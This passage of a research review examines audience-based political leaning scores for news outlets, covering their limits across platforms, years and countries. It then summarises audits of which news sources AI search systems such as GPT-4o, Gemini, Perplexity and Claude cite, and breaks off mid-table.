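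Others share a story to attack it. Because Green and colleagues left out quote tweets, such attacks probably don't explain much of their result. A small check in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (2025), by Goel, Green and colleagues, also suggests that attacks are uncommon. Three people read 100 tweets that linked to articles from trustworthy outlets, posted by users who had also shared at least five fake news articles. A majority of the readers saw criticism of the article, the outlet or the media in only three tweets. With only 100 tweets, the true rate could easily be several times higher, and the result may not apply to other users.

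### Accurate stories, misleading uses

Goel and colleagues studied a related problem with labels that rate the reliability of whole outlets. They used Twitter data from May 2018 to November 2021 to find mainstream articles that were especially popular with people who also shared fake news. They defined fake news as articles from sites that NewsGuard listed as regularly publishing false content.

One such article was a 2012 New York Times report headlined "As More Vote by Mail, Faulty Ballots Could Impact Elections". People later used it to support the false claim that postal voting had led to widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and some said that even the Times agreed. If most of these people were Republicans, as seems likely, their shares would have moved the newspaper's audience-based score to the right for reasons unrelated to its own politics.

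The Washington Post headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths" was accurate but could mislead, because most Americans had been vaccinated. Suppose that 900 people in a group of 1,000 are vaccinated, and that 1% of them die, compared with 5% of the unvaccinated. Nine vaccinated and five unvaccinated people die, so most of the dead are vaccinated even though the vaccine cuts the risk by four-fifths. *Behind the Paper*, an article by the researchers about their study, reports that the Post changed the headline three days later, after it had become popular among opponents of vaccination.

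To see whether this happened more widely, Goel and colleagues used software to extract short claims, such as "vaccine kill people", from fake news and from statements that fact-checkers had found false. They then searched mainstream articles for these claims. Articles popular with fake news sharers contained an average of 0.94 of the claims, compared with 0.58 in other articles from the same outlets. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the partisanship of each article's audience.

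The software processes one sentence at a time, so it counts a false claim even if the article rejects it in the next sentence. Some of the difference could therefore come from articles that correct misinformation. The data also cannot show what each person meant by sharing an article. But the examples show that people can use an accurate report for a purpose its author never intended, which neither a reliability label nor a leaning score for the outlet would reveal.

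### Portals, platforms and opinion pages

A single score is least informative when a domain contains work by many publishers. Yahoo, for example, republishes articles from other news organisations alongside its own. Its score combines the audiences for all these articles, so a conservative magazine's article and a liberal newspaper's article get the same number if people share them from Yahoo. The same article could also get one score on Yahoo and a different one on the original publisher's site.

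Mediaite posts clips of politicians and commentators from across the political spectrum, and its score in Green and colleagues' data is near zero. On Facebook, 95% of its stories had an audience noticeably different from the site's average, so the domain score described almost none of them well.

The problem is worse for platforms where users post their own material. A score for youtube.com describes everyone who shares YouTube links, whether they link to a socialist's channel, a conservative's channel or a video about repairing bicycles. Counting each person only once can also pull the scores of very popular platforms towards zero. Researchers can get a more useful score by treating each channel or account as a separate source. If their data contain only domains, reporting such platforms separately is better than counting them as centrist outlets.

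Newspapers have a milder version of this problem when their news and opinion pages differ. Scoring the two separately would help with the Wall Street Journal, whose opinion pieces are prominent among the stories Republicans share most. It would not solve the problem entirely, because scores also vary within the opinion pages. The two New York Times editorials on voter registration and the Scalise shooting scored almost a full point apart.

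### The case for domain scores

A major advantage of domain scores is that chance affects them much less than it affects scores for single stories. If sharers vary in political leaning as much as those of the New York Times, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.26 for a story with 20 shares and about ±0.01 for a domain with 10,000. A domain's score could still change over the years as its audience changes, but it won't change much because a few people happened to notice a particular story.

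Domain scores can also cover pages that hardly anyone has shared. An article published this morning has no sharing history, and many older articles never attract enough shares to be scored individually. If the outlet has a score, a researcher can at least say what kind of audience the outlet usually attracts. Yang and colleagues could cover so many websites partly because they didn't need enough data to score each page.

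The outlet is also the right thing to measure for some questions, such as which publishers a search engine sends readers to or whose brands people see most often. A story-level score would measure something else, since the Wall Street Journal gains a visitor whether the article appeals to Democrats or Republicans.

Domain scores can give the right average even for questions about articles, if the articles are a representative selection. Outlet B in the earlier example has five stories at -0.8 and five at +0.8, so its domain score is zero. Someone who picks its stories at random will get an average close to that score, while someone who picks only the first five will get -0.8. Errors for individual stories cancel out in a large random sample, but not when people, or an AI search system, consistently choose one kind of story.

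Green and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes need domain scores for practical or theoretical reasons. They suggest that the two methods may give similar results outside social media, where users don't select stories for one another, and advise deciding case by case.

### What story-level scoring costs

Story-level scoring requires researchers to discard most of the articles they collect. Both studies did so, though for somewhat different reasons:

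| Data | Initial collection | Final collection | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues, Twitter | 1,404,035 links from 82,293 domains | 369,675 links from 718 domains | Non-political links and domains with fewer than 1,000 shares |
| Green and colleagues, Facebook | 5,545,381 links from 1,132 domains | 214,995 links from 780 domains | Links with too little activity, non-political links and domains with fewer than ten links |
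| Goel and colleagues, Twitter | About 14.6 million links from 4,000 domains | About 420,000 links from 2,400 domains | Links that fewer than 20 people shared |

The table's first count for Green and colleagues' Twitter collection already excludes links with fewer than ten shares. They also removed some links because they were studying politics. Goel and colleagues' figures show the effect of a popularity cutoff more clearly because their initial collection contained only news articles. Requiring at least 20 sharers removed about 97% of those articles, even though the panel had more than 1.6 million people.

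Twenty sharers are also too few for a precise score. If sharers' leanings vary as much as they do among New York Times sharers, a margin of error of 0.1 takes about 134 shares. For a domain score, those shares can come from anything the outlet publishes. Scoring 1,000 of its stories separately with the same precision would take about 134,000 shares, divided evenly among the stories. Sharing is concentrated on a few popular stories, so even that total would leave many stories without a reliable score.

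## Do the scores hold for other platforms, years and countries?

A domain score describes only the people in its data, however large the dataset. For DomainDemo, these are registered American voters who posted on Twitter under their own names between 2011 and 2022. Using the scores for readers elsewhere, or for today's audiences, assumes that the two parties' supporters differ in much the same way across places and over time.

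### Who is in the panel

Yang and colleagues' panel is younger and whiter than registered voters overall, with slightly fewer men and Republicans. Some of this difference reflects who uses Twitter. According to Pew figures cited by Shugars, Gitomer and colleagues (2021) in *Pandemics, Protests, and Publics*, adult American Twitter users had a median age of 40, compared with 47 for all adults, and 21% were Republicans, compared with 26% of all adults. But the panel is also whiter, slightly younger and more female than voters who use Twitter, so matching accounts to voters by name and place has probably skewed it further.

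Shugars and colleagues studied the same panel, which covers about 3% of adult American Twitter users. Black Americans make up about the right share of the panel, but Hispanic Americans are slightly underrepresented and Asian Americans are significantly underrepresented. The researchers could not tell whether the matching rule excludes these groups or whether members of these groups use their real names less often. People who don't vote are missing altogether.

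The shortage of Republicans matters least, because the formula divides by the number of panel members in each party, but it doesn't correct for age, sex or race. Suppose 2% of young Democrats and 1% of young Republicans share a site, while among older people the figures are 1% and 2%. If 70% of the panel members in each party are young, the Democratic rate is 1.7% and the Republican rate 1.3%, for a score of -0.13. If only 40% are young, the rates are 1.4% and 1.6%, and the score is +0.07. The panel's make-up matters when the gap between the parties differs from one group to another, though an outlet's gap probably seldom reverses with age as it does in this example. A researcher with counts for each combination of age and party could reweight them to match the electorate.

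Hughes, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Using Administrative Records and Survey Data to Construct Samples of Tweeters*, compared Twitter users matched to voter records with users who had told a survey that they were registered to vote. The two samples differed in demographics and party but behaved similarly, especially in how active they were. This is somewhat reassuring, but similarly active users may still share links to different outlets.

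### Sharers and readers

In Pew research cited by Shugars and colleagues, the most active 10% of Twitter users produced nearly 80% of the content. They tweeted about 138 times a month, while the median user tweeted twice. Only 47.7% of the panel posted anything in the first nine months of 2020, despite the pandemic, mass protests and an election campaign.

DomainDemo limits the influence of prolific users by counting each person once per domain, but it can't count people who read an outlet and never post a link to it. If equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans read a site, but 6% of its Democratic readers and 2% of its Republican readers post a link to it, its sharing score is -0.50, while a score based on reading would be zero.

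Facebook data provide a partial check, because the company records what people view as well as what they share. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Ideology of Audiences for Web Links and Domains*, calculated separate domain scores from shares, likes and views and found no significant difference between them. However, their estimates suggested that people who viewed a domain's links were more moderate than those who shared or liked them.

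Both findings can be true if viewing scores are closer to the middle than sharing scores but in nearly the same order. Suppose every viewing score is two-thirds of the sharing score. The two rankings are then identical, but a site at -0.45 by sharing is at -0.30 by viewing, which moves it from left-leaning to centre under a cut-off of -0.33. Sharing data are therefore safer for ranking outlets than for counting how many lean left or right. Browsing records could give different results, because they measure visits to an outlet's own site rather than views on Facebook.

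*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* found that users at both ideological extremes were more likely than those in the middle to comment, like or react angrily, which may help explain why sharers are less moderate.

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) also found that conservative users split into two groups, one engaging with moderate sources and the other with more extreme ones.

Share counts also overstate how many people see partisan material. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) analysed 130,448 widely circulated Facebook links from 2017 to 2022. More shares generally meant more views, but the relationship was much weaker for links with intensely partisan audiences. A fiercely partisan article therefore tends to reach fewer readers than an ordinary news report with the same number of shares.

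Replies give a different picture from shares. Freelon, in *Tweeting Left, Right & Center*, estimated the ideology of people who replied to five outlets' Twitter accounts between November 2016 and June 2018, using the politicians, celebrities and media accounts they followed. In a random sample of American users from March 2019, 67% were left of centre. Applying the DomainDemo formula to Freelon's percentages, with that sample as the baseline, gives these scores:

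| Outlet | People replying who were left of centre | Score against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 69.4% | -0.06 |
| New York Times | 67.8% | -0.02 |
| Yahoo News | 53.9% | +0.27 |
| CNN | 53.0% | +0.29 |
| Fox News | 36.9% | +0.55 |

(The scores are a new calculation and only approximate, because the replies and the baseline come from different years.)

CNN scores -0.132 based on shares and +0.29 based on replies. Hostile replies probably explain the difference, since Freelon found that users were more likely to insult news outlets than to praise them. Counting replies as a sign of readership would therefore make CNN's audience appear right-leaning.

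### One platform or several

Twitter and Facebook scores from the 2010s rank outlets in much the same order, which is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on one company's users. But both platforms had large numbers of users from each party, unlike several newer platforms.

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, compared seven platforms: X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They collected 10,966,502 posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024. They measured each site's quality with a score that combines six sets of expert ratings. To measure political leaning, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate each site from -5 (extremely favourable to Democrats or liberals) to +5 (extremely favourable to Republicans or conservatives), and checked the ratings against established measures.

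They then compared links posted by the same user to see whether those to liberal or conservative sites got more likes and reshares. This design prevents a popular user's large following from making that user's favourite outlets look more engaging.

A site's political leaning had no significant effect on engagement across the seven platforms combined, but it did on individual platforms, where links did better if they shared the leaning of most of the news there. The correlation between a platform's average leaning and the advantage of conservative links was 0.78, though this is a rough figure because it comes from only seven platforms.

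The results for quality were more consistent. On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites got more engagement than the same user's links to higher-quality ones, with a gap of about 7% between the lowest and highest quality. Findings from X alone would therefore have generalised to the other platforms for quality but not for politics.

Mosleh and colleagues measured engagement with links, not the politics of each outlet's audience, so their results don't show how much any outlet's score would change across platforms. They do show a problem for scores based on reshares or likes, because on a conservative platform, links to conservative sites get extra reshares and most of the users who could reshare them are conservatives.

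DomainDemo's formula adjusts for the number of people in each party, but the adjustment is less reliable on a platform where one party greatly outnumbers the other. If 95 of a platform's 9,500 Republicans and five of its 500 Democrats share a site, both rates are 1% and the score is zero. If two more Democrats shared it, the score would move to -0.17. The few Democrats who use such a platform are also unlikely to be typical of their party, and a larger sample wouldn't solve that.

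"Sharing" can also mean different things on different platforms. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared news links on six platforms during the 2020 and 2024 American elections. Its YouTube links came from video descriptions, which a channel's owner writes. Its Reddit links came from a single political community, and its 2020 Facebook data covered only public pages, public groups and verified profiles. A score based on the YouTube links would describe people who make videos, rather than the ordinary voters sharing articles whom DomainDemo's scores describe.

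### What has changed since 2022

DomainDemo's data end in April 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and in 2023 he ended researchers' free access to its data and renamed it X. The scores therefore describe the platform before its owner, its rules and many of its users changed.

Political posting on Twitter shifted sharply toward Republicans between 2020 and 2024. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used the American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey that interviewed 7,449 people after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 one. Törnberg weighted Twitter users by how often they said they posted about politics. Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points on this measure in 2020. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points.

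X's user base changed less and still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024. Many Democrats had stopped posting but continued to visit. A score based on who shares links on X would miss these people, unlike a score based on who reads the links.

Di Martino and colleagues found a matching change in the links. By Media Bias/Fact Check's labels, left-wing sites fell from 16% of rated news links on Twitter in 2020 to 10% in 2024, and left-centre sites fell from 48% to 34%. They also compared how engagement was divided among 79 popular news domains, using a measure that equals 1 when the proportions are the same and 0 when there is no overlap. Between 2020 and 2024, the similarity was 0.80 for YouTube, 0.72 for Reddit and 0.66 for Facebook, but only 0.48 for Twitter. Twitter in 2020 was more similar to Bluesky in 2024 (0.61) than to Twitter in 2024.

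Some of this shift may come from differences between the two Twitter collections. The 2020 collection contained 69.6 million rated links and the 2024 one 1.45 million, and different teams assembled them. But the survey and the Twitter data both point to the same shift, and they are unlikely to share the same errors.

People who stayed on the platform mostly kept the same political leaning. Di Martino and colleagues followed 6,786 users who posted at least ten times in both election years. Of those on the left in 2020, 96.2% were still on the left in 2024, and 87.4% of those on the right were still on the right. The researchers inferred these positions from the outlets each person shared, so the finding is really about news habits. It suggests that the overall change came mainly from people leaving, arriving or posting less.

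### Would the scores move?

If Democrats leave a platform at random, an outlet's score doesn't necessarily change, because the baseline adjusts for party size, but it can change if those who leave are especially fond of that outlet.

In the earlier imaginary panel of 600,000 Democrats and 400,000 Republicans, 6,000 Democrats and 2,000 Republicans share a site, and its score is -0.33. If half the Democrats leave, including 4,500 of the 6,000 who share the site, only 1,500 of the remaining 300,000 Democrats share it. That rate of 0.5% equals the Republican rate, so the score rises to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about the site and it has published nothing different.

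The findings of Törnberg and of Di Martino and colleagues are good evidence that X has changed. But neither study broke down individual outlets' audiences by party in both years, so they don't establish whether the audience of CNN or the New York Times has moved left or right. Mainstream outlets would appear further right on X if their most loyal Democratic sharers had left the platform, and further left if Republicans who once shared them had switched to partisan sites.

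DomainDemo could help show how scores changed before 2022, because its data are divided by month. However, Yang and colleagues' published scores cover the whole period at once, so they can hide such changes. Suppose 1% of Democrats and 0.5% of Republicans share a site in the first half of the period, and the figures are reversed in the second half. The site's score moves from -0.33 to +0.33. If different people share it in each half, 1.5% of each party shares it over the whole period, and the published score is zero.

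The all-time score also changes slowly, because it counts each person once and anyone who has shared a site stays in its audience permanently. For example, a site that 4% of each party had shared by the end of 2019 would score zero. If Republicans then stopped sharing it and another 0.5% of Democrats shared it for the first time, its all-time score would move only to -0.06, while a score for the later period alone would be -1.

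Monthly scores would reveal such a break, but smaller sites would need a year or more of data for each score, because a domain with the minimum of 50 sharers has fewer than one new sharer a month on average. The panel also ages, because it contains nobody who joined Twitter after March 2017. An apparent shift in an outlet's audience could therefore come from older members becoming inactive. Following only people who stayed active throughout would help to distinguish a real shift from this effect, but the sample would be smaller.

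Updating the scores would require a new panel, and researchers now have less data to build one. Facebook research also lost a data source when Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. The tool had supplied the 2020 Facebook data for Di Martino and colleagues, and its replacement works differently. The team's rated Facebook links fell from 5.2 million in 2020 to about 660,000 in 2024. When the collection method changes between two years, it is harder to tell whether the audience changed too.

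### Foreign outlets in American data

DomainDemo scores any domain that at least 50 members of its panel of American voters have shared, wherever the publisher is based. A score for *El País*, a Spanish newspaper, or Sina, a Chinese web portal, therefore reflects the politics of the American voters who share its links, not the politics of readers in Spain or China.

Those Americans are an unusual group. They may have family in the country, speak its language, study it or live near people who do. Suppose most Americans who share *El País* are Spanish speakers in Democratic cities. The newspaper would get a left-leaning score even if they didn't choose it for its politics. A conservative Spanish newspaper might get a similar score, because the same people could share both.

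The gaps in the panel matter more for foreign outlets than for American ones. The panel underrepresents Hispanic and Asian Americans, who include many of the people most likely to share news in Spanish or Chinese. Immigrants without citizenship are almost entirely absent, because they can't register to vote in federal elections. Foreign outlets have few sharers to begin with, so missing some of them can change the score considerably.

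Americans may also use a foreign outlet to follow American news. A British newspaper that covers US politics closely could attract Democrats with that coverage, whatever its position on British taxes or schools. Its score would be useful for studying what Americans read, but wouldn't reliably show the newspaper's political position in Britain.

### Scoring outlets in several countries

One remedy is to compute a separate score in each country. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* did this for eight countries using 999 million tweets about COVID-19 posted between March and November 2020. Most countries have no public equivalent of American voter files, so the researchers started with politicians whose positions they knew.

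They then used label spreading, which passes those positions through a network. A user who mostly retweets left-wing politicians gets a left-wing score, and so does someone who mostly retweets that user. Repeating this gives scores to people who have never retweeted a politician. An outlet's score in a country is the average score of the people there who shared its links.

*The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* found that users formed two political groups, with fewer people between them, in six of the eight countries it covered, all except France and Turkey. It also found that an outlet's audience could differ between countries. CNN's audience was more politically balanced in Spain than in the United States, a difference that a single worldwide score for cnn.com would hide.

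Scores can be compared across countries only if "left" means something similar in each. The researchers looked at people who retweeted accounts in more than one country and found that those on one side at home rarely favoured the opposite side abroad. France was again an exception. The check is sensible, but people who follow politics in two countries are not typical users, and conversations about COVID-19 may divide people differently from conversations about taxes or immigration.

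An issue's political meaning can also differ between countries. The same paper gives the example of abortion, which divides Americans sharply by ideology but is generally permitted in many European countries. Opinions about abortion would help sort Americans into left and right but would work badly elsewhere.

### When one axis is too few

American scores place each news domain on a line between Democrats and Republicans. In a country with five or six significant parties, researchers have to decide how to arrange the parties on a line, and that decision can determine the scores.

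In Italy's 2018 election, for example, the Five Star Movement, a populist party that rejected the labels of left and right, won the most votes. Suppose a researcher places the centre-left Democratic Party at -1, the Five Star Movement at 0 and the right-wing League at +1. A site shared only by Five Star supporters would score zero, and so would a site shared equally by Democratic Party and League supporters. The scale would describe both sites as equally centrist, even though their audiences are completely different.

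The Multi-Party Media Partisanship Attention Score, developed for that election, measures attention across several parties instead of two sides. *News Consumption and Partisan Attention*, a set of research notes on Fabio Giglietto's website, reports that sources aligned with the Five Star Movement and the League had more insular Twitter audiences than others. On Facebook, insular sources received more shares per comment, while sources that reached several parties' supporters received more comments per share. Insularity is how concentrated an audience is, so a left-right average would have missed these differences.

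*Selective Sharing of News Items and the Political Position of News Outlets* places twelve German outlets on a left-right scale based on which members of parliament link to them on Twitter. For each outlet, it calculates the correlation between seven parties' positions on that scale and how often their members link to the outlet. The correlation is positive if parties further right link to it more often.

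This method uses information from all seven parties but still produces one number. Suppose parties at both ends of the scale share one outlet heavily and parties in the middle ignore it, while another outlet has the opposite pattern. If both patterns are symmetrical, both correlations are zero, so the outlets get the same score even though different parties share them.

Gaisbauer, Pournaki and Ohme, in *Ideological Asymmetries, but no Fragmentation*, mapped news sharing on German Twitter in March 2023 in two dimensions rather than one, and checked those dimensions against a survey. A second dimension can separate people whom a single scale would place together. For example, someone who wants higher welfare spending and less immigration may average out at the same point as someone who wants lower spending and more immigration, although the two may read different newspapers. The drawback is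 that "left-leaning" no longer has one obvious meaning, and results have to be shown on a map instead of as a single number.

### Surveys outside the United States

In surveys, researchers can ask people about their politics instead of inferring it from their retweets. Richard Fletcher and colleagues asked people in several countries to place themselves on a left-right scale. Researchers can combine such answers with data on news use to describe each outlet's audience. If an outlet's users average 4 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and the national average is 5, its audience is one point left of the country as a whole. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* found a strong correlation between its Twitter scores and a survey covering 12 countries.

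*News Media Use and Crime Perceptions*, a Swedish study, uses the same audience-profile approach. Respondents reported how often they had used each outlet in the past month, from never to daily. The outlets included public broadcasters, national newspapers, and five left-wing and six right-wing alternative news sites. The answers distinguish daily readers from people who visited once, but the study, like other surveys, covers only a short list of outlets.

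The same self-placement can mean different things in different countries. A Swede and an American who both choose 4 may want very different levels of taxation. Subtracting each country's average gives an outlet's position relative to its own public, which is useful within that country but does not put Swedish and American newspapers on a common scale.

Audience-based scores are also more informative where people more strongly prefer news that matches their politics. Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, combined browsing histories and survey answers from more than 7,000 people in six democracies. People selected political news by ideology more strongly than other news, and this difference was especially large in the United States. Scores that count visits to sport and recipe pages may therefore understate how divided the audience for an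 outlet's political coverage is. Where political selection is weaker than in the United States, outlets with very different content can have similar audiences, so a score near zero is weaker evidence that an outlet is centrist.

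## What have audits of AI systems found?

Source audits of AI systems borrow their method from audits of search engines. In a 2023 *Nature* study, Ronald Robertson and colleagues compared the news Google Search showed people with the news they chose to engage with. The users' choices were more partisan than Google's results. According to Yang, who reviews this and earlier research, Google also tends to show more left-leaning sources, regardless of the user's politics, and seldom shows low-credibility ones.

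AI search systems give users fewer links to choose from than ordinary search engines do. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search systems with Google and Bing, and found an average of 4.3 links per AI answer and 10.3 per page of ordinary results. Someone who dislikes the first outlet on a results page can click on another, but an AI search system has already picked a few sources and summarised them.

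Auditors often compare AI systems with ordinary search engines, but search engines also differ from one another. Poudel and Weninger (2026), in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, collected results from the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in autumn 2024. They searched for each of 57 contentious topics alone, with "Biden on" before it and with "Trump on" before it. Google returned the most politically neutral sources, while Bing and DuckDuckGo were more likely to return right-leaning ones. On all three engines, adding Trump's name unexpectedly moved the results towards left-leaning sources. An AI system could therefore look right-leaning compared with Google News but not compared with Bing News, and a small change in the wording of the question could alter the result.

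### Yang's audit of twelve models

The main audit based on DomainDemo scores is Yang's, from July 2025. Yang used questions from users of AI Search Arena, a platform where people ask two AI systems a question and choose the better answer. Most earlier auditors had written their own questions. Yang's data cover 24,069 conversations over seven weeks between March and May 2025.

The 12 models were four search versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, five versions of Perplexity's Sonar and three versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. They produced 366,087 citations to 83,533 domains, and 9% of the citations went to news outlets. Most of the questions had no obvious connection to politics, and many were about technology, sport or entertainment.

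Yang classified the outlets with cut-offs of -0.33 and +0.33, a two-to-one gap between the parties' sharing rates. The results by provider were:

| Provider | News citations | News as a share of all citations | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,643 | 19.1% | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 5,396 | 7.9% | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 19,826 | 7.7% | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

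(The first two columns of figures add up Yang's counts for individual models.)

The centre shares in the table differ from those in Yang's text, which gives 75.2% for Google and 72.8% for Perplexity. With those figures, Google's three shares would add up to 102.3% and Perplexity's to 97.6%. Swapping the two centre shares brings the totals to 99.9% and 100%, so Yang probably reversed them by mistake. The apparent error does not affect the left-leaning and right-leaning shares.

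Yang describes the overall pattern as a "pronounced liberal bias". Most citations from every provider went to centre outlets, so this description is based on how much more often the models cited left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones. Which provider looks most one-sided depends on the measure. Google's models had the largest left-leaning share, but OpenAI's models cited about 48 left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one, compared with about 33 for Google and 20 for Perplexity. OpenAI's ratio is very imprecise because only about 23 of its news citations (0.3%) went to right-leaning outlets.

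Models from different providers also cited different mixes of news outlets. Yang compared these mixes using cosine similarity, which is 0 for two models with no outlets in common and 1 for two that cite the same outlets in the same proportions. Models from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99, compared with 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different providers.

OpenAI's models relied most heavily on a few outlets. Reuters, the Associated Press, the Financial Times and Axios together received 48.7% of their news citations, and all four count as centre. Google's models cited indiatimes.com most, at 4.3% of their news citations, and Perplexity's cited the BBC most, at 3.2%. The category of a single outlet therefore affects OpenAI's totals much more than the others'.

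On quality, the three providers were similar. Between 89.7% and 96.2% of their news citations went to outlets that Yang classified as high-quality.

### Did the questions make the difference?

Users might have asked different systems different kinds of questions, so Yang used a regression to compare the systems' answers to similar questions. The regression covered 9,098 answers to English questions, and each answer had at least one news citation. Yang calculated the percentage of each answer's news citations that were left-leaning, then estimated how this percentage varied with the provider, the user's country, the length of the answer, and the topic, purpose and wording of the question.

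In simplified form, the result was:

Left-leaning percentage = 18.5 + 4.0 (if Google) - 2.8 (if OpenAI) + adjustments for everything else

Perplexity is the regression's reference category, so it has no term of its own. For otherwise identical questions and answers, Google's left-leaning share would be about 6.7 percentage points higher than OpenAI's, compared with 11.8 points in the raw shares. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the regression gives every answer equal weight and leaves out questions in other languages, but Google's share is higher in both.

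Yang also says the starting value of 18.5%, compared with 2.5% in the matching regression for right-leaning news, confirms a persistent left-leaning tendency. This is weak support because the starting value describes a hypothetical answer to an American user with every numerical input set to zero, including the number of citations, and every answer in the regression had at least one citation. The raw shares are better evidence of the overall pattern.

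The user's country mattered more than the provider. The left-leaning share was about 10 points higher in answers to users in Mexico and Russia than in answers to American users, and 7.5 points higher in answers to users in China. For users in Mexico, the right-leaning share was also 5.5 points higher, so the centrist share was lower.

Yang expected questions about current news to produce more politically charged citations, but found no significant association. Yang concludes from this that the patterns come mainly from the AI systems rather than the questions. The regression does not support so strong a conclusion, because several measures of a question's wording were significantly related to the left-leaning share, and all the variables together explained only 12% of the variation between answers.

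### Did users prefer one side's sources?

Because users of AI Search Arena pick a winner, Yang could also test whether they liked answers with left-leaning or right-leaning sources better. The test used 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user chose one of them. It relied on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score, *q*, based on features such as its length and the leaning of its sources:

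Probability that the user prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(-(q of A - q of B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 52.5% if A leads by 0.1, and 73% if A leads by 1. The features that predict people's choices are those that raise the score.

Users preferred longer answers. The political leaning of the cited outlets, their quality, and the proportion of citations that went to news had no significant effect on users' preferences.

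This result rules out a strong general preference, but not a small one. With 1,534 comparisons, the margin of error for a typical feature is at least 0.1 on the model's scale, so the test could easily have missed a feature that raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 52%. That margin is this report's estimate, not Yang's. The analysis also did not include the users' own politics. If liberals preferred answers with left-leaning sources and conservatives preferred answers with right-leaning ones, the effects could cancel out. Many users may also not have looked at the links.

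At least one other audit has since used DomainDemo. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses its scores, along with NewsGuard's reliability ratings, to describe the sources that models with web search cite when they check political claims. Its questions are all political, unlike most of Yang's.

### Three models against Google News

Several other audits use Media Bias/Fact Check's labels instead of audience data. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) argues against this altogether and points out, among other things, that the broad Left and Right categories contain further subdivisions. Under the site's current bands, outlets scoring -5.1 and -7.5 are both Left, although the site also calls the second Far Left.

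Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, used these labels to compare Google News with three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every evening from 15 to 21 May 2025, they asked each model for the ten latest online articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and sea-level rise. They compared the resulting 504 answers with 168 pages of Google News results for the same topics and days.

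The audit converted the labels to a scale from -3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right) and estimated how much each model's outlets differed in leaning from those of Google News, adjusting for topic and each link's position in the list. The outlets given by GPT-4o-Mini and Claude were further right than those of Google News. Gemini's were slightly further left, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

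These results are relative. If, for example, Google News averaged -0.8 on this scale and GPT-4o-Mini averaged -0.5, GPT-4o-Mini would be to the right of Google News while still citing mostly left-leaning outlets. The rightward difference reported here for an OpenAI model is therefore compatible with the leftward lean Yang reports.

Part of the difference came from Google News featuring the New York Times and the Guardian much more prominently than the models did. The models also used fewer domains, between 117 and 157 each, compared with 291 for Google News. Claude often linked to official and campaigning bodies, such as the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Civil Liberties Union, instead of news organisations.

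Minici and colleagues also compiled a list of 68 outlets with publicly documented partnerships with OpenAI. GPT-4o-Mini placed these outlets higher in its lists than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of the links.

Jaidka and Furniturewala had earlier found a similar result on leaning, according to Yang. They sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections to Google News and to a search tool that combined GPT-4o with a news database. The AI tool was slightly less left-leaning than Google News, but it returned less relevant and lower-quality articles.

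### Does it matter who is asking?

If a system adapts to its users, it may have no single leaning to measure. Minici and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the reader was rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left-wing or right-wing, in all 16 combinations. None of these descriptions significantly changed their findings. Repeating a request also changed little. When they put ten topics to GPT-4o-Mini ten times each, the typical overlap between two lists of links was 0.8, equivalent to two lists of nine links sharing eight.

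*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a more recent audit of AI agents, did find an effect. It gave an agent a pool of articles and scored the ones the agent cited using political ratings of their publishers. When the user identified as a Republican or expressed distrust of the media, the citations moved to the right. When the user identified as a Democrat, they moved slightly to the left, but whether that shift was statistically distinguishable from zero depended on how the score treated short lists of citations.

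The main score in that audit is based on an answer's first three citations. It is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of articles cited. An answer that cites a single right-leaning article therefore scores +1, the same as an answer that cites three. The alternative score always divides by three, so the single article scores +0.33. The Republican and media-distrust effects appeared with both scores, but the Democratic effect was clear only with the alternative.

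The two audits tested different systems and used different set-ups. One used a fixed pool of articles, which isolates the choice of which articles to cite, while Minici and colleagues measured searching and choosing together. Either difference could explain why only one audit found an effect of the user's politics.

### Six AI search engines and 55,936 queries

Zhang and colleagues covered more products than any of the audits above. They entered 55,936 queries into ChatGPT (GPT-5 Instant), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Perplexity (Sonar), Grok 3, Microsoft's Copilot Search and Google's AI Mode, as well as ordinary Google and Bing search. About a quarter of the queries were trending keywords from Google and X in July and August 2025. Most of the rest were related questions that Google suggested, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora. Entertainment, society and sport were the most common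 subjects.

They scored the cited domains from -10 (left) to +10 (right) using Media Bias/Fact Check. About half the ratings came as categories without a number, so the researchers gave each of those domains the average value for its category. The results, in order from right to left, were:

| System | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Google (ordinary search) | -0.53 | -0.20 |
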